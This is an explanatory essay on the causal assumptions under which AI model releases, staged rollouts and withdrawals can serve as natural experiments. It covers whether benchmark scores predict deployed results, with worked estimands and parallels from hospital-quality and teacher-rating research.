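# Causal assumptions needed to treat AI model releases as natural experiments

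## What makes a model release a natural experiment?

Companies that release AI models usually publish benchmark scores with them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, gives a model software problems and counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes the tests from the original fix. Buyers use these scores to judge how useful a model will be in their own work. After some months of use, there are also records such as code that projects accepted, support tickets that staff closed or harms that users reported, and people may want to compare these with the scores.

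Comparing the average results of work done with a higher-scoring model and a lower-scoring one does not by itself show whether the benchmark predicts anything about use, because nobody randomly assigned the models to people and tasks. Researchers therefore look for events that come close to random assignment, and the release or withdrawal of a model is an obvious candidate. In June 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used this withdrawal to compare the model with Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

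In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control assigns people to conditions almost at random, and the researcher compares the groups. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi et al., 2020) gives the classic case, John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London. Two water companies served houses in the same area more or less haphazardly. One of them moved its intake pipe to a cleaner source, and fewer of its customers died. In a quasi-experiment, as many writers use the term, an event or programme also splits people into groups, but the split is not clearly close to random. When a fast food chain chose to print calorie counts on its menus, the people who ate there may have differed from those who ate elsewhere. A plain observational comparison has no such external event. De Vocht and colleagues put people who change their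 diet of their own accord in this class, and a programmer who switches from L to H because she wants to try it belongs there too.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, finds the term applied to real lotteries run by someone other than the researcher, to "as if random" events, and to almost any study with a treated and an untreated group. In her own, stricter definition, an external event makes it partly a matter of chance who gets the treatment, but the researcher does not know the probabilities, and the groups need not be comparable. She imagines assigning applicants to a programme by blowing a fan at a stack of paper forms and taking those that fall to the floor. If the stack is in alphabetical order, the forms with surnames early in the alphabet fall first, and because surnames are correlated with ethnicity and much else, the chosen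 applicants may differ from the rest in those ways too.

### Potential outcomes and the four conditions

Let $i$ stand for one use of a model: a given person with a given task at a given time. Write $Y_i(H)$ for the result this use would have had with H, and $Y_i(L)$ for the result it would have had with L. These are its potential outcomes. The result might be 1 if a project accepts the code within a week and 0 otherwise. The effect of H rather than L on this one use is $Y_i(H) - Y_i(L)$, and the average effect is

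$$\tau = E[Y_i(H) - Y_i(L)].$$

For each use $i$, we observe only $Y_i(Z_i)$, the result with the model $Z_i$ that actually served it. If a programmer fixed a bug with H on Tuesday, we don't observe what would have happened if she had used L instead. Rerunning her prompt on L would not tell us, because the result includes what she does with the answer, and she has already seen H's. Every estimate of $\tau$ therefore has to infer the missing results from other uses, and four conditions make that inference valid.

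Independence of assignment and potential outcomes requires that

$$(Y_i(H), Y_i(L)) \perp Z_i \mid X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is whatever the researcher has recorded about the use beforehand, such as the programming language or the person's experience. Among uses that look alike on $X_i$, which model served them must have nothing to do with how well they would have gone under either one. It matters in practice what goes into $X_i$. Hua pooled pull requests (proposed code changes that a project can accept, or "merge") from seven days in July and August 2026 and found that those naming Opus 4.8, the lower-scoring model, got merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and the same project the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

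Overlap requires that

$$0 < \Pr(Z_i = H \mid X_i = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

so that every kind of use had some chance of either model. Suppose that hospitals run models only on their own servers and that H is available only through its developer's. Then there are no hospital uses of H, and no amount of data on hospitals using L will supply them.

The notation $Y_i(H)$ is well defined only if the other two conditions hold. The first is no interference, meaning that the result of use $i$ depends only on the model serving that use: $Y_i(z_1, \dots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i)$. The second is that "H" names one treatment, so if H comes in versions $h$ and $h'$, they must give the same result, $Y_i(h) = Y_i(h')$. The statistician Donald Rubin called these two conditions together the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. When all four conditions hold, the gap between H's and L's average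 results among uses with the same $X_i$ equals the average effect for those uses, and averaging the gaps over the whole population gives $\tau$.

| Condition | What it requires when the treatments are released models | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Price, timing, licence, marketing and product integration do not differ between H and L in ways that affect results; users do not choose between them for reasons tied to the results they would get | H comes built into a popular code editor and L does not |
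| Overlap | Every kind of user and task in the comparison could have had either model | A bank's rules allow only L |
| One version of each treatment | Each model name stands for one system, or for versions that perform alike | The developer of H changes its safety filter halfway through |
| No interference | One model's release or use does not change results with the other | Users leaving L for H free up L's servers and make it faster |

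Whether the effects of price or integration are a nuisance depends on the question. Researchers have to remove them to learn what the model itself does, but someone choosing a product may want them included.

### Before-after comparisons and difference-in-differences

The simplest way to use a release date is to compare one group before and after it. Let $G_i = 1$ mark people who work with L in period 1 and have H by period 2. The before-after comparison is $E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid G_i = 1]$. If we read it as the effect of H, we attribute to H everything that changed between the periods. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) names two other possible causes in its setting: authors' English may improve over the years, and their co-authors change.

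Difference-in-differences adds a second group, $G_i = 0$, that stays on L throughout. In the textbook version, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out, the target is the average effect on the treated,

$$\tau_2 = E[Y_{i2}(H) - Y_{i2}(L) \mid G_i = 1].$$

The missing piece is $Y_{i2}(L)$, how the people who got H would have done in period 2 without it. The parallel trends assumption supplies it:

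$$E[Y_{i2}(L) - Y_{i1}(L) \mid G_i = 1] = E[Y_{i2}(L) - Y_{i1}(L) \mid G_i = 0].$$

In words, both groups would have changed equally had neither received H. The researcher can then take the treated group's own starting average, add the other group's change, and use the sum as the missing average. Subtracting it from what the treated group actually achieved leaves

$$\tau_2 = E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid G_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid G_i = 0].$$

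Suppose a support team that gets H goes from solving 60 percent of its tickets at first contact to solving 70 percent, while a team that stays on L goes from 50 to 57. The before-after comparison gives 10 points and the difference-in-differences gives 3. The 10-point gap between the teams at the start does not by itself bias the second estimate. As Roth and colleagues point out, difference-in-differences allows for selection into treatment as long as the resulting bias is the same size in both periods. That suits model releases, where early adopters may well be better at their jobs than everyone else, but they must not also have been improving faster.

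Two further requirements are easy to overlook. The first is no anticipation, which means the release must not affect results before it happens. If a programmer hears that H is due next week and saves her hard problems for it, L will look better in period 1 than it is. The second is that the untreated group's recorded results must be its results without the treatment, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists as causal consistency. This requirement fails if some of the people recorded as using L reach H through a colleague's account.

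### Whom each kind of release leaves unexposed

A difference-in-differences needs people without the new model, and release events differ mainly in who those people are.

A simultaneous global launch leaves almost nobody unexposed to serve as a control group. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, researchers had to use comparison groups that it presumably affected less. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared posting on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with posting on four other platforms, which removes weekly shocks common to all five. Its estimate is relative to platforms that ChatGPT may also have affected. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compared authors from two groups of institutions with different language backgrounds. It acknowledges that both groups could use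 ChatGPT, that the data do not record who did, and that an article published in 2023 might have been written before the launch. The paper therefore presents its result as a difference in how the two groups shifted after 2022, and does not claim to show an effect of adopting a language model.

In a staged rollout, people who do not yet have access serve as the unexposed group until they get it. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this gap in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They estimate that access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110. The estimated change in the share of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent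 interval from −6.4 to +1.3. The treatment is access to the tool, because they could not reliably tell who had used it, and the comparison is with having no such tool rather than with having L. Some staged rollouts are less well documented. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Mistral, a French developer, moved its chatbot accounts to a new product in phases from 14 September 2026 without stating which model the new reasoning option used.

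In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, so nobody is formally excluded. In practice, the unexposed are those who lack the hardware or skill to run the model and whose software suppliers have not yet added it. This is a poor substitute for random assignment, because the same lack of hardware and skill probably affects how well they work with any model. Exposure also starts at different times, as people begin using the model when they install it or when a hosting company offers it. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a clean withdrawal is not really possible.

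When a model is withdrawn, the exposed group is the people who lose access to it, rather than people who gain access. The unexposed group is people who were not using the model or who live where it stayed available. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a regional comparison. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France or Portugal and estimated the effects of the ban and of its lifting separately. The Fable 5 suspension was not limited to a region. The order barred foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch the model off for all customers to comply, while its other models stayed available.

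Hua therefore had to use developers who had never used Fable 5 as the comparison group. There were 8,908 of them, all users of Opus 4.8. The treated group was the 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the order. Fable 5's share of the treated group's pull requests fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent during the suspension, then rose to 27 percent after access returned. The share of their pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access than without it (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

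That small estimate is weaker evidence about the benchmark than it might seem, because the treated group was already getting about 93 percent of its pull requests merged before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. A placebo comparison between two periods without Fable 5, where the true effect is zero, gave an estimate of −2.6 points. Its interval includes zero, but it is larger in magnitude than the main estimate, which suggests that the design could not have distinguished a modest gain from ordinary drift.

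The government's order determined the day on which users lost Fable 5, but not who had adopted the model in its first three days or who returned to it afterwards. The service had also changed slightly by the time they returned. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports a new safety classifier, which sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and a cap on how much of a subscriber's weekly allowance could go to the model.

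### Why a release date is not a lottery

Releases attract researchers because their dates are public and ordinary users do not set them. Results from before a release are unaffected by the new model, and the records often exist already, so a study can begin after the event. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) treats ChatGPT's launch as an external event that speakers could not have foreseen, and uses six years of earlier speech as a baseline. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes natural experiments as more realistic than trials, but says researchers give up control and often any detail about individual tasks. Titiunik adds that a clear line between before and after makes it easier to catch a false assumption, since a treatment cannot have affected what came earlier.

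But a release date determines only when people can start using H. They choose whether to use it, so they are not randomly assigned to a model. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, offered GPT-3.5 from the start and had GPT-4 fully set up six months later, in October 2023. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studies 246 users who moved to the newer model, and calls the change an "intervention" determined by the users themselves.

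The developer doesn't choose the release date at random either. Titiunik uses "external" to mean external to the people under study, so someone else may have chosen the date deliberately. A company can time a launch to match a rival's or to wait for server capacity, and it can change the product on the same day. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports that Reddit users experience releases as changes in reliability, access and continuity as well as in capability. Early access would be random if a company drew account numbers by lot. Titiunik calls this kind of design a randomized third-party experiment, and her example is the Texas senate, whose members once drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four.

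Without random assignment, even a precise release date can yield a misleading estimate of a model's effect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimated the effect of ChatGPT's launch on posting in several kinds of Reddit community, then ran the same regression at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and its true effect was zero. The launch estimates were not unusual compared with those for the earlier dates. For the window immediately before the launch, the regression showed an apparent fall of 0.142 log points in monthly posts, or about 13 percent.

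## What does a comparison of benchmark rank with deployed results estimate?

Suppose a release worked like a lottery, and researchers used it to measure without bias the average effect of using H rather than L. They still wouldn't know whether the benchmark on which H leads is a guide to results in use, because H differs from L in much besides its score. A third question is whether training for a higher score would help a developer's customers. People often treat these three questions as one when they compare a leaderboard with results. Each has its own estimand (the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate), and evidence that settles one may leave the other two open.

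### Three estimands

The pairwise effect, $\tau_{jk}$, is the average effect of using model $j$ rather than model $k$. Estimating it requires the same four conditions as before but no benchmark scores, so a researcher could estimate it for two models that nobody has ever benchmarked.

A question about the benchmark needs many models. Let $s_j$ be model $j$'s score on a stated test, run in a stated way. The validation equation is

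$$\tau_{jk} = \theta\,(s_j - s_k) + \varepsilon_{jk}.$$

The slope $\theta$ is the average gain in deployed results associated with one extra point of score, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is the part of the pairwise effect that the score gap does not predict. The benchmark is a good guide if $\theta$ is clearly above zero and the $\varepsilon$ terms are small compared with the effects users care about. If $\theta$ is above zero but the $\varepsilon$ terms are large, higher-scoring models do better on average, yet a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two models will often get the worse one.

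One pair of models cannot separate $\theta$ from $\varepsilon$. Hua's estimated gain of 1.4 points in merged pull requests, divided by Fable 5's 10.8-point benchmark lead, is 0.13 points per benchmark point. But a slope of 0.25 fits the estimate equally well if this pair happened to fall 1.3 points below the line.

The third estimand is the effect of a training change. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define it for a training recipe $\psi$, which covers everything a developer controls in training, and a change $a$ to that recipe, such as adding mathematical text:

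$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = E[y(a) \mid \psi] - E[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi].$$

Here $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change and $y(\emptyset)$ the outcome without it. The treatment is the change to the recipe, not the higher score, because nobody can set a score directly. A developer can build a larger model, clean its data or train it on problems like those in the test. Any of these might add five points, but their effects on users might be very different, so "the effect of five more points" has no definite value until someone specifies how the points were gained.

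Released models are a poor source of evidence on the effects of training changes. König and colleagues describe how newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may be the reason, but developers have also started training on data that resembles benchmark tasks. Because both trends follow calendar time, separating their effects takes assumptions that the public data cannot test. A benchmark could therefore have had a high $\theta$ for years because general improvements raised both scores and usefulness, while a developer that now trains for the test could still raise its score without making its model more useful.

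### A worked example

Take three models with scores of 60, 70 and 80, and suppose we know their effects on some deployed outcome exactly. Relative to the first model, they are 0, 4 and 5 percentage points. The mean score is 70 and the mean effect is 3, so the least-squares slope is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{(-10)(0-3) + (0)(4-3) + (10)(5-3)}{(-10)^2 + 0^2 + 10^2} = \frac{50}{200} = 0.25.$$

A 10-point lead therefore predicts a gain of 2.5 points. The actual 10-point steps brought 4 and 1.

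| Models compared, by score | Score gap | Predicted effect | Actual effect | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 against 60 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 80 against 70 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 80 against 60 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The line predicts two and a half times the actual gain from the step from 70 to 80, so it would mislead someone deciding whether to pay for that step. It does this even though the benchmark does well by the usual measures, ranking the three models correctly and accounting for 89 percent of the variance in their effects. Rank alone would be even less useful for the decision because it omits the distances between models.

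The slope can be unbiased even when the pairwise effects are biased. Suppose that higher-scoring models also came with better software around them, which added 0, 1 and 2 points to the results of the first, second and third models. The measured effects would be 0, 5 and 7, and the slope would rise to 0.35. If instead the better software came only with the models scoring 60 and 80, and added 1 point to each, every comparison with the middle model would be off by a point, but the slope would stay at 0.25. Estimating $\theta$ requires only that the biases be unrelated to the score gaps, whereas a study of one pair requires the bias in that pair to be zero. However, estimating $\theta$ also requires many models, which is hard when there are few releases, and applying it to a new model assumes that the new model's score relates to its usefulness as the old models' scores did.

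### Forecasts that survive confounding

Some people want only a forecast. A company that hosts several models might want to predict, from scores alone, how many of next month's users will report a solved task. For this it needs

$$E_{\text{past}}[Y \mid s] = E_{\text{future}}[Y \mid s],$$

which means that the average result at a given score must be the same in the setting where the company uses the forecast as in the setting where it learned the relation.

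Suppose that skilled programmers always pick the top-scoring model, and that its users do well only because of their skill. A forecast that its users will do well will be right as long as skilled programmers keep picking it, even though the model itself contributes nothing. The forecast will fail if an employer moves all its staff to that model, because the novices among them will not do as well as past users did. Confounding matters to a forecaster only when the future setting differs from the past one in this way, but choosing a model because of the forecast often creates such a difference. The employer changed who uses the model, and so needed the pairwise effect.

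### Price and integration as confounders or as part of the treatment

People get a model together with a price, a licence, a product and a set of safeguards. Write $Y_i(m, c)$ for the result of use $i$ with model $m$ in package $c$, and $c_H$ and $c_L$ for the packages in which H and L are sold. A buyer who can have each model only as sold wants to know the effect of the compound treatment,

$$E[Y_i(H, c_H) - Y_i(L, c_L)].$$

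A researcher validating a benchmark wants to compare the models inside one common package,

$$E[Y_i(H, c) - Y_i(L, c)].$$

The two are connected. Adding and subtracting $Y_i(L, c_H)$, the result with L inside H's package, gives

$$Y_i(H, c_H) - Y_i(L, c_L) = [Y_i(H, c_H) - Y_i(L, c_H)] + [Y_i(L, c_H) - Y_i(L, c_L)].$$

Suppose H comes inside a code editor and its users complete 70 percent of their tasks, while L comes in a chat window and similar users complete 60 percent. If L would have reached 67 percent inside the editor, the model accounts for 3 of the 10 points and the editor for 7. For a buyer who will get H with the editor, all 10 points count. For a researcher studying the effect of the gap in benchmark scores, the editor is a confounder, and crediting all 10 points to that gap would overstate the model's part more than threefold. A developer who calls both models from her own software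 can't assume either the 10-point or the 3-point difference, since H's advantage there may differ from its advantage in the editor. Researchers therefore have to state which $c$ they mean.

Price is harder to classify because it affects both how people use a model and who uses it. If users of an expensive model send it shorter requests to save money, a buyer who pays the same price will probably do the same, so the effect belongs to the package. But if only well-funded teams pay for H, their results might have been just as good with L. Funding is then a confounder for the buyer as well as the researcher, since paying H's price does not make the buyer's team well funded. A launch discount was part of the treatment for the first users, but someone who buys a year later will not get it.

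### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a version of the validation problem since the 1980s. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so they would like to use a surrogate, a measure that is easier to obtain and stands in for the outcome that matters. In 1989, Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* sets out his main criterion, which in slightly simplified notation is

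$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t)),$$

where $Z$ is the treatment group, $S(t)$ the surrogate's history up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at that time. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment group must tell us nothing more about the risk.

The counterpart for benchmarks would be that once we know a model's score, we learn nothing more about its results from knowing which model it is. Every $\varepsilon_{jk}$ in the validation equation would then be zero. This is difficult to check. In a trial, each patient has her own value of the surrogate, so researchers can compare treated and untreated patients with the same value. But a model has one score for all its users, so holding the score fixed usually leaves no other model to compare it with. Researchers can test the criterion only when two models have the same score,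 and it fails if their results differ.

The criterion has been hard to apply even in trials. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too little statistical power to confirm it. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that meeting it does not establish causation, because the surrogate and the final outcome may have common causes. For example, a generally fitter patient may have both a shrinking tumour and a longer life. In the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use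 in practice.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues turned to data from many trials at once. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* explains that a surrogate needs two correlations in this approach. Patients with better surrogate values must have better outcomes, and treatments with larger effects on the surrogate must have larger effects on the outcome. Only the correlation between treatment effects has a counterpart for benchmarks, since all users of a model share its score. This is essentially the validation equation, with trials in place of pairs of models. But the medical version starts from effects measured in randomised trials, while the pairwise effects for released models are themselves in doubt.

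### Hospital scores and ambulances

Hospital quality scores are a closer parallel because they describe the provider, as a benchmark score describes the model. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes these scores and ties some payments to them. Critics argue that the sickest patients may go to the best hospitals, and that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for this.

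In *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, Doyle, Graves and Gruber got around the problem by using the way ambulances are assigned. Where several ambulance companies serve an area, the one that answers a call depends largely on rotation or on which vehicle is free, and companies differ in the hospitals they favour. For each patient, they calculated the average quality score of the hospitals to which the ambulance company took its other patients. They then used an instrumental-variables design, comparing patients from the same postal code and the same kind of place, such as a private home or a nursing home, and using only the differences in hospital quality that the ambulance company could account for. The sample had 546,700 episodes of 29 conditions, such as a broken hip or a stroke, that leave people little choice about going to hospital.

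One of the scores measures how often a hospital gives care of proven benefit, such as aspirin for heart attack patients on arrival. In an ordinary regression with controls for patients' health, a hospital scoring about 10 points higher had one-year mortality 0.4 percentage points lower, which was not statistically significant. In the ambulance comparison, the difference was 3.8 percentage points (standard error 1.4), and average mortality was 37.2 percent. Sicker patients going to better hospitals would produce this pattern. If programmers save their hardest problems for the top-scoring model, a plain comparison of results will understate that model's advantage in the same way.

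An official forecasting deaths among the patients who usually arrive at a high-scoring hospital can use the 0.4, but the 3.8 is the relevant figure for a patient whose ambulance could go to either hospital.

The slope also depended on the outcome. The score for care of proven benefit had no detectable effect on whether patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals with high readmission rates were 2.7 percentage points more likely to readmit a comparable patient, but the readmission rate did not predict one-year mortality. A benchmark likewise has a separate $\theta$ for each deployed outcome, and it may predict whether code is accepted without predicting harms.

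The same study shows why $\theta$ does not give the effect of a change that raises the score. The score for care of proven benefit covers seven practices for heart attack, pneumonia and heart failure, yet the results were broadly similar when the economists left out patients with those conditions. Giving aspirin to heart attack patients does not help a patient with a broken hip, so the score presumably picks out hospitals that are good in general. A hospital that raised its score by following the seven practices more often might therefore see little of the 3.8-point gain. The average score rose from 73.2 in 2005 to 97.8 in 2015, and the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.4, so the score distinguished fewer hospitals from one another.

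The estimates apply to emergencies. The design would fail if some companies gave better care in the ambulance. In earlier work with the same method, Doyle and colleagues found that differences in survival appeared only after the first day, which counts against ambulance care as the cause.

### Teacher ratings and staff moves

School districts in the United States rate teachers by "value added", an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores, adjusted for the pupils' earlier scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, ask how well ratings from a teacher's other classes forecast her effect on a new one. They define $\lambda$ as the average gain in test scores from random assignment to a teacher rated one unit higher, and forecast bias as $B = 1 - \lambda$. The rating and the outcome are in the same unit, so an unbiased rating has $\lambda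 = 1$. Benchmark rank and deployed results are in different units, so there is no correct value to compare a $\theta$ of 0.25 against. A researcher can check only whether $\theta$ differs from zero and whether the estimate also holds for new models.

The design uses staff moves. When a highly rated teacher leaves the fourth grade of a school, the next group of fourth graders has lower-rated teachers on average, and their scores should fall by the amount the ratings predict. In data from a large city district, forecast bias was 2.6 percent, with an upper confidence limit of 9.1 percent. For ratings that ignored pupils' earlier test scores, the bias was more than 40 percent.

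Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced the main result in North Carolina and then ran a placebo test. Changes in teacher ratings predicted pupils' scores from the year before they met the new teacher, with a slope of 0.144 (standard error 0.021), even though the new teacher could not have affected those scores. He concluded that staff moves coincide with changes in how well prepared the pupils are, and after adjusting for this he put forecast bias at around 15 percent.

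In their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argue that the placebo test is faulty. The ratings come from past test scores, so a pupil's earlier score can enter both sides of the regression. When they left out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the placebo slope in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052 and was no longer significant, while the main estimate barely changed. This is strong evidence that much of the placebo result came from the overlap in scores. But Rothstein also found that ratings varied with pupils' race and family income in North Carolina, which past scores cannot explain as easily. Chetty and colleagues report no such pattern for parents' income in New York.

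How much the dispute matters depends on the use. By the count in the reply, all the estimates from staff moves imply that at least 86 percent of the differences in ratings are real, which is enough for predicting what a district would gain on average by hiring on ratings. Judging one teacher is another matter. Write $\mu_j$ for teacher $j$'s true effect and $b_j$ for the lasting bias in her rating. Then, in Rothstein's notation,

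$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu_j) + \operatorname{cov}(\mu_j, b_j)}{V(\mu_j) + V(b_j) + 2\operatorname{cov}(\mu_j, b_j)}.$$

If $\operatorname{cov}(\mu_j, b_j) = -V(b_j)$, then $\lambda$ is exactly 1 even though individual ratings are wrong, because the errors cancel in the average. Both sides accept this distinction between average and individual accuracy. A benchmark can have the same defect. In the worked example, 2.5 was right on average for a 10-point lead but wrong for both actual steps.

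A slope estimated in one setting must be tested separately to see whether it holds in another. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger found in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates* that, in Los Angeles, ratings earned in one school were unbiased forecasts of a teacher's effect in another, even where average scores were very different. Applying a $\theta$ from software companies to hospitals would require similar evidence.

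### What the scores measure and which ones developers publish

Medicare defines its hospital scores and computes them for every hospital. AI developers, by contrast, often choose which benchmarks to report, and it is often unclear what a benchmark measures.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, distinguish criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs, such as intelligence, which cannot be measured directly. They apply the distinction to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, and little to claims about general reasoning. The claim that the model will help a working chemist needs separate evidence.

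Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models, $A$ is the added assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. One of their cases is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Policymakers who use it to choose a forecasting model must assume that its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions they will base on the forecasts. This is close to assuming that $\theta$ is positive and the $\varepsilon$ terms are small for the outcome at stake.

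Many benchmarks come with little support for such assumptions. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half justified why they measure what they should. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so for the rest a reader cannot easily tell whether a score gap is more than chance. Random error in the scores pulls the estimated $\theta$ toward zero, so a weak relation between a benchmark and deployed results may be due to noise in the benchmark, its irrelevance to deployment, or both.

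Developers' choice of which tests to publish adds another problem. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. The count leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers may report more benchmarks. Still, the announcements will offer few common tests for ranking many pairs of models from different companies.

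Selective reporting can also produce a ranking where no difference exists. Suppose H and L are equally good, so $\tau_{HL}$ is zero, and by chance each leads on five of ten benchmarks. If H's developer announces only the five that H won, H ranks first on every published test. A researcher who takes the ranking from the announcement and finds no difference in use might conclude that benchmarks do not predict results, even though all ten scores together would have correctly predicted a tie. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the benchmark before looking at the announcements or the deployed results, and running it the same way on every model in the comparison.

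## Can price, licence and product integration explain the difference?

Even if researchers choose a sound benchmark in advance and run it the same way on every model, higher-scoring models may do better in use because of their price, licence or integration (the software and default settings through which people reach them). These factors last as long as the model is on sale, so waiting for launch publicity to fade doesn't remove their effect. Collecting data on more users doesn't remove it either, because a million users of each of two models still provide a comparison between only two packages of model, price, licence and integration.

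### How the package affects results

Price affects what people use a model for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models, to study demand for models. They measured usage in tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge, and capability with an index of eight benchmarks. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 51 out of 100 on this index, and those used for translation averaged 32. People doing search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while people translating text paid an average of $0.17.

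Such differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose models H and L both complete 90 percent of translation tasks and 50 percent of programming tasks, but H costs more, so programming makes up 80 percent of the tasks H receives and 20 percent of those L receives. H then completes 58 percent of its tasks and L completes 82 percent, although the two are equally good. If the records include the kind of task, researchers can compare H and L within each kind. The comparison is still biased if programmers save their hardest problems for the expensive model.

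The licence determines who can host a model and who can change it. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, but hosting a closed model requires a contract with its developer. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models had a single host in late 2025, while 14 open models had at least ten. Buyers can also fine-tune an open model on their own data, which may give them better results than the original model's score would predict.

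Licences also affect who uses a model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that banks, hospitals and public administrations need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded file provides neither. But organisations that must run a model on their own machines can only use open weights. If these two groups do different work, open and closed models will have different results for reasons unrelated to their scores.

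Integration affects how well a model works in practice. In a coding agent, the software around the model writes its instructions, selects which files it receives, runs its code and handles failures. Taboga argues that this software accounts for much of the quality users observe, but he bases this on how the products are built and does not measure the effect. Default placement also changes who uses a model, because people who never open the settings get the model the product's maker chose.

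There is little direct evidence on licences and defaults. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) leaves open how much licence terms matter, and how much it matters that some applications work best with one particular model. Researchers could test these effects directly by changing the default model for randomly chosen users of one product, or by offering the same weights to similar customers under two licences.

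### Omitted-variable bias

Let $w_j$ be the amount of integration that comes with model $j$, and suppose that the model's average deployed result is

$$y_j = \alpha + \beta s_j + \gamma w_j + u_j,$$

where $s_j$ is its score and $u_j$ is everything else, which we assume is unrelated to both. Here $\beta$ is the gain per point of score when every model comes in the same package, and $\gamma$ is the effect of one more unit of integration. Suppose also that higher-scoring models tend to come with more integration:

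$$w_j = \pi + \delta s_j + v_j,$$

with $v_j$ unrelated to the score. Substituting this into the equation for results gives

$$y_j = (\alpha + \gamma\pi) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,s_j + (\gamma v_j + u_j).$$

A researcher who regresses results on scores and leaves integration out will therefore find

$$\text{observed slope} = \beta + \gamma\delta.$$

Economists call the term $\gamma\delta$ omitted-variable bias. The bias is zero if integration doesn't affect results ($\gamma = 0$) or is unrelated to scores ($\delta = 0$).

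Suppose a 10-point increase in a model's score raises the share of tasks completed by 2 percentage points. Models that score 10 points higher also have 0.5 more units of product integration, and each unit raises the share by 4 percentage points. The observed increase per 10 points of score is then $2 + 4 \times 0.5 = 4$ percentage points, twice the true effect.

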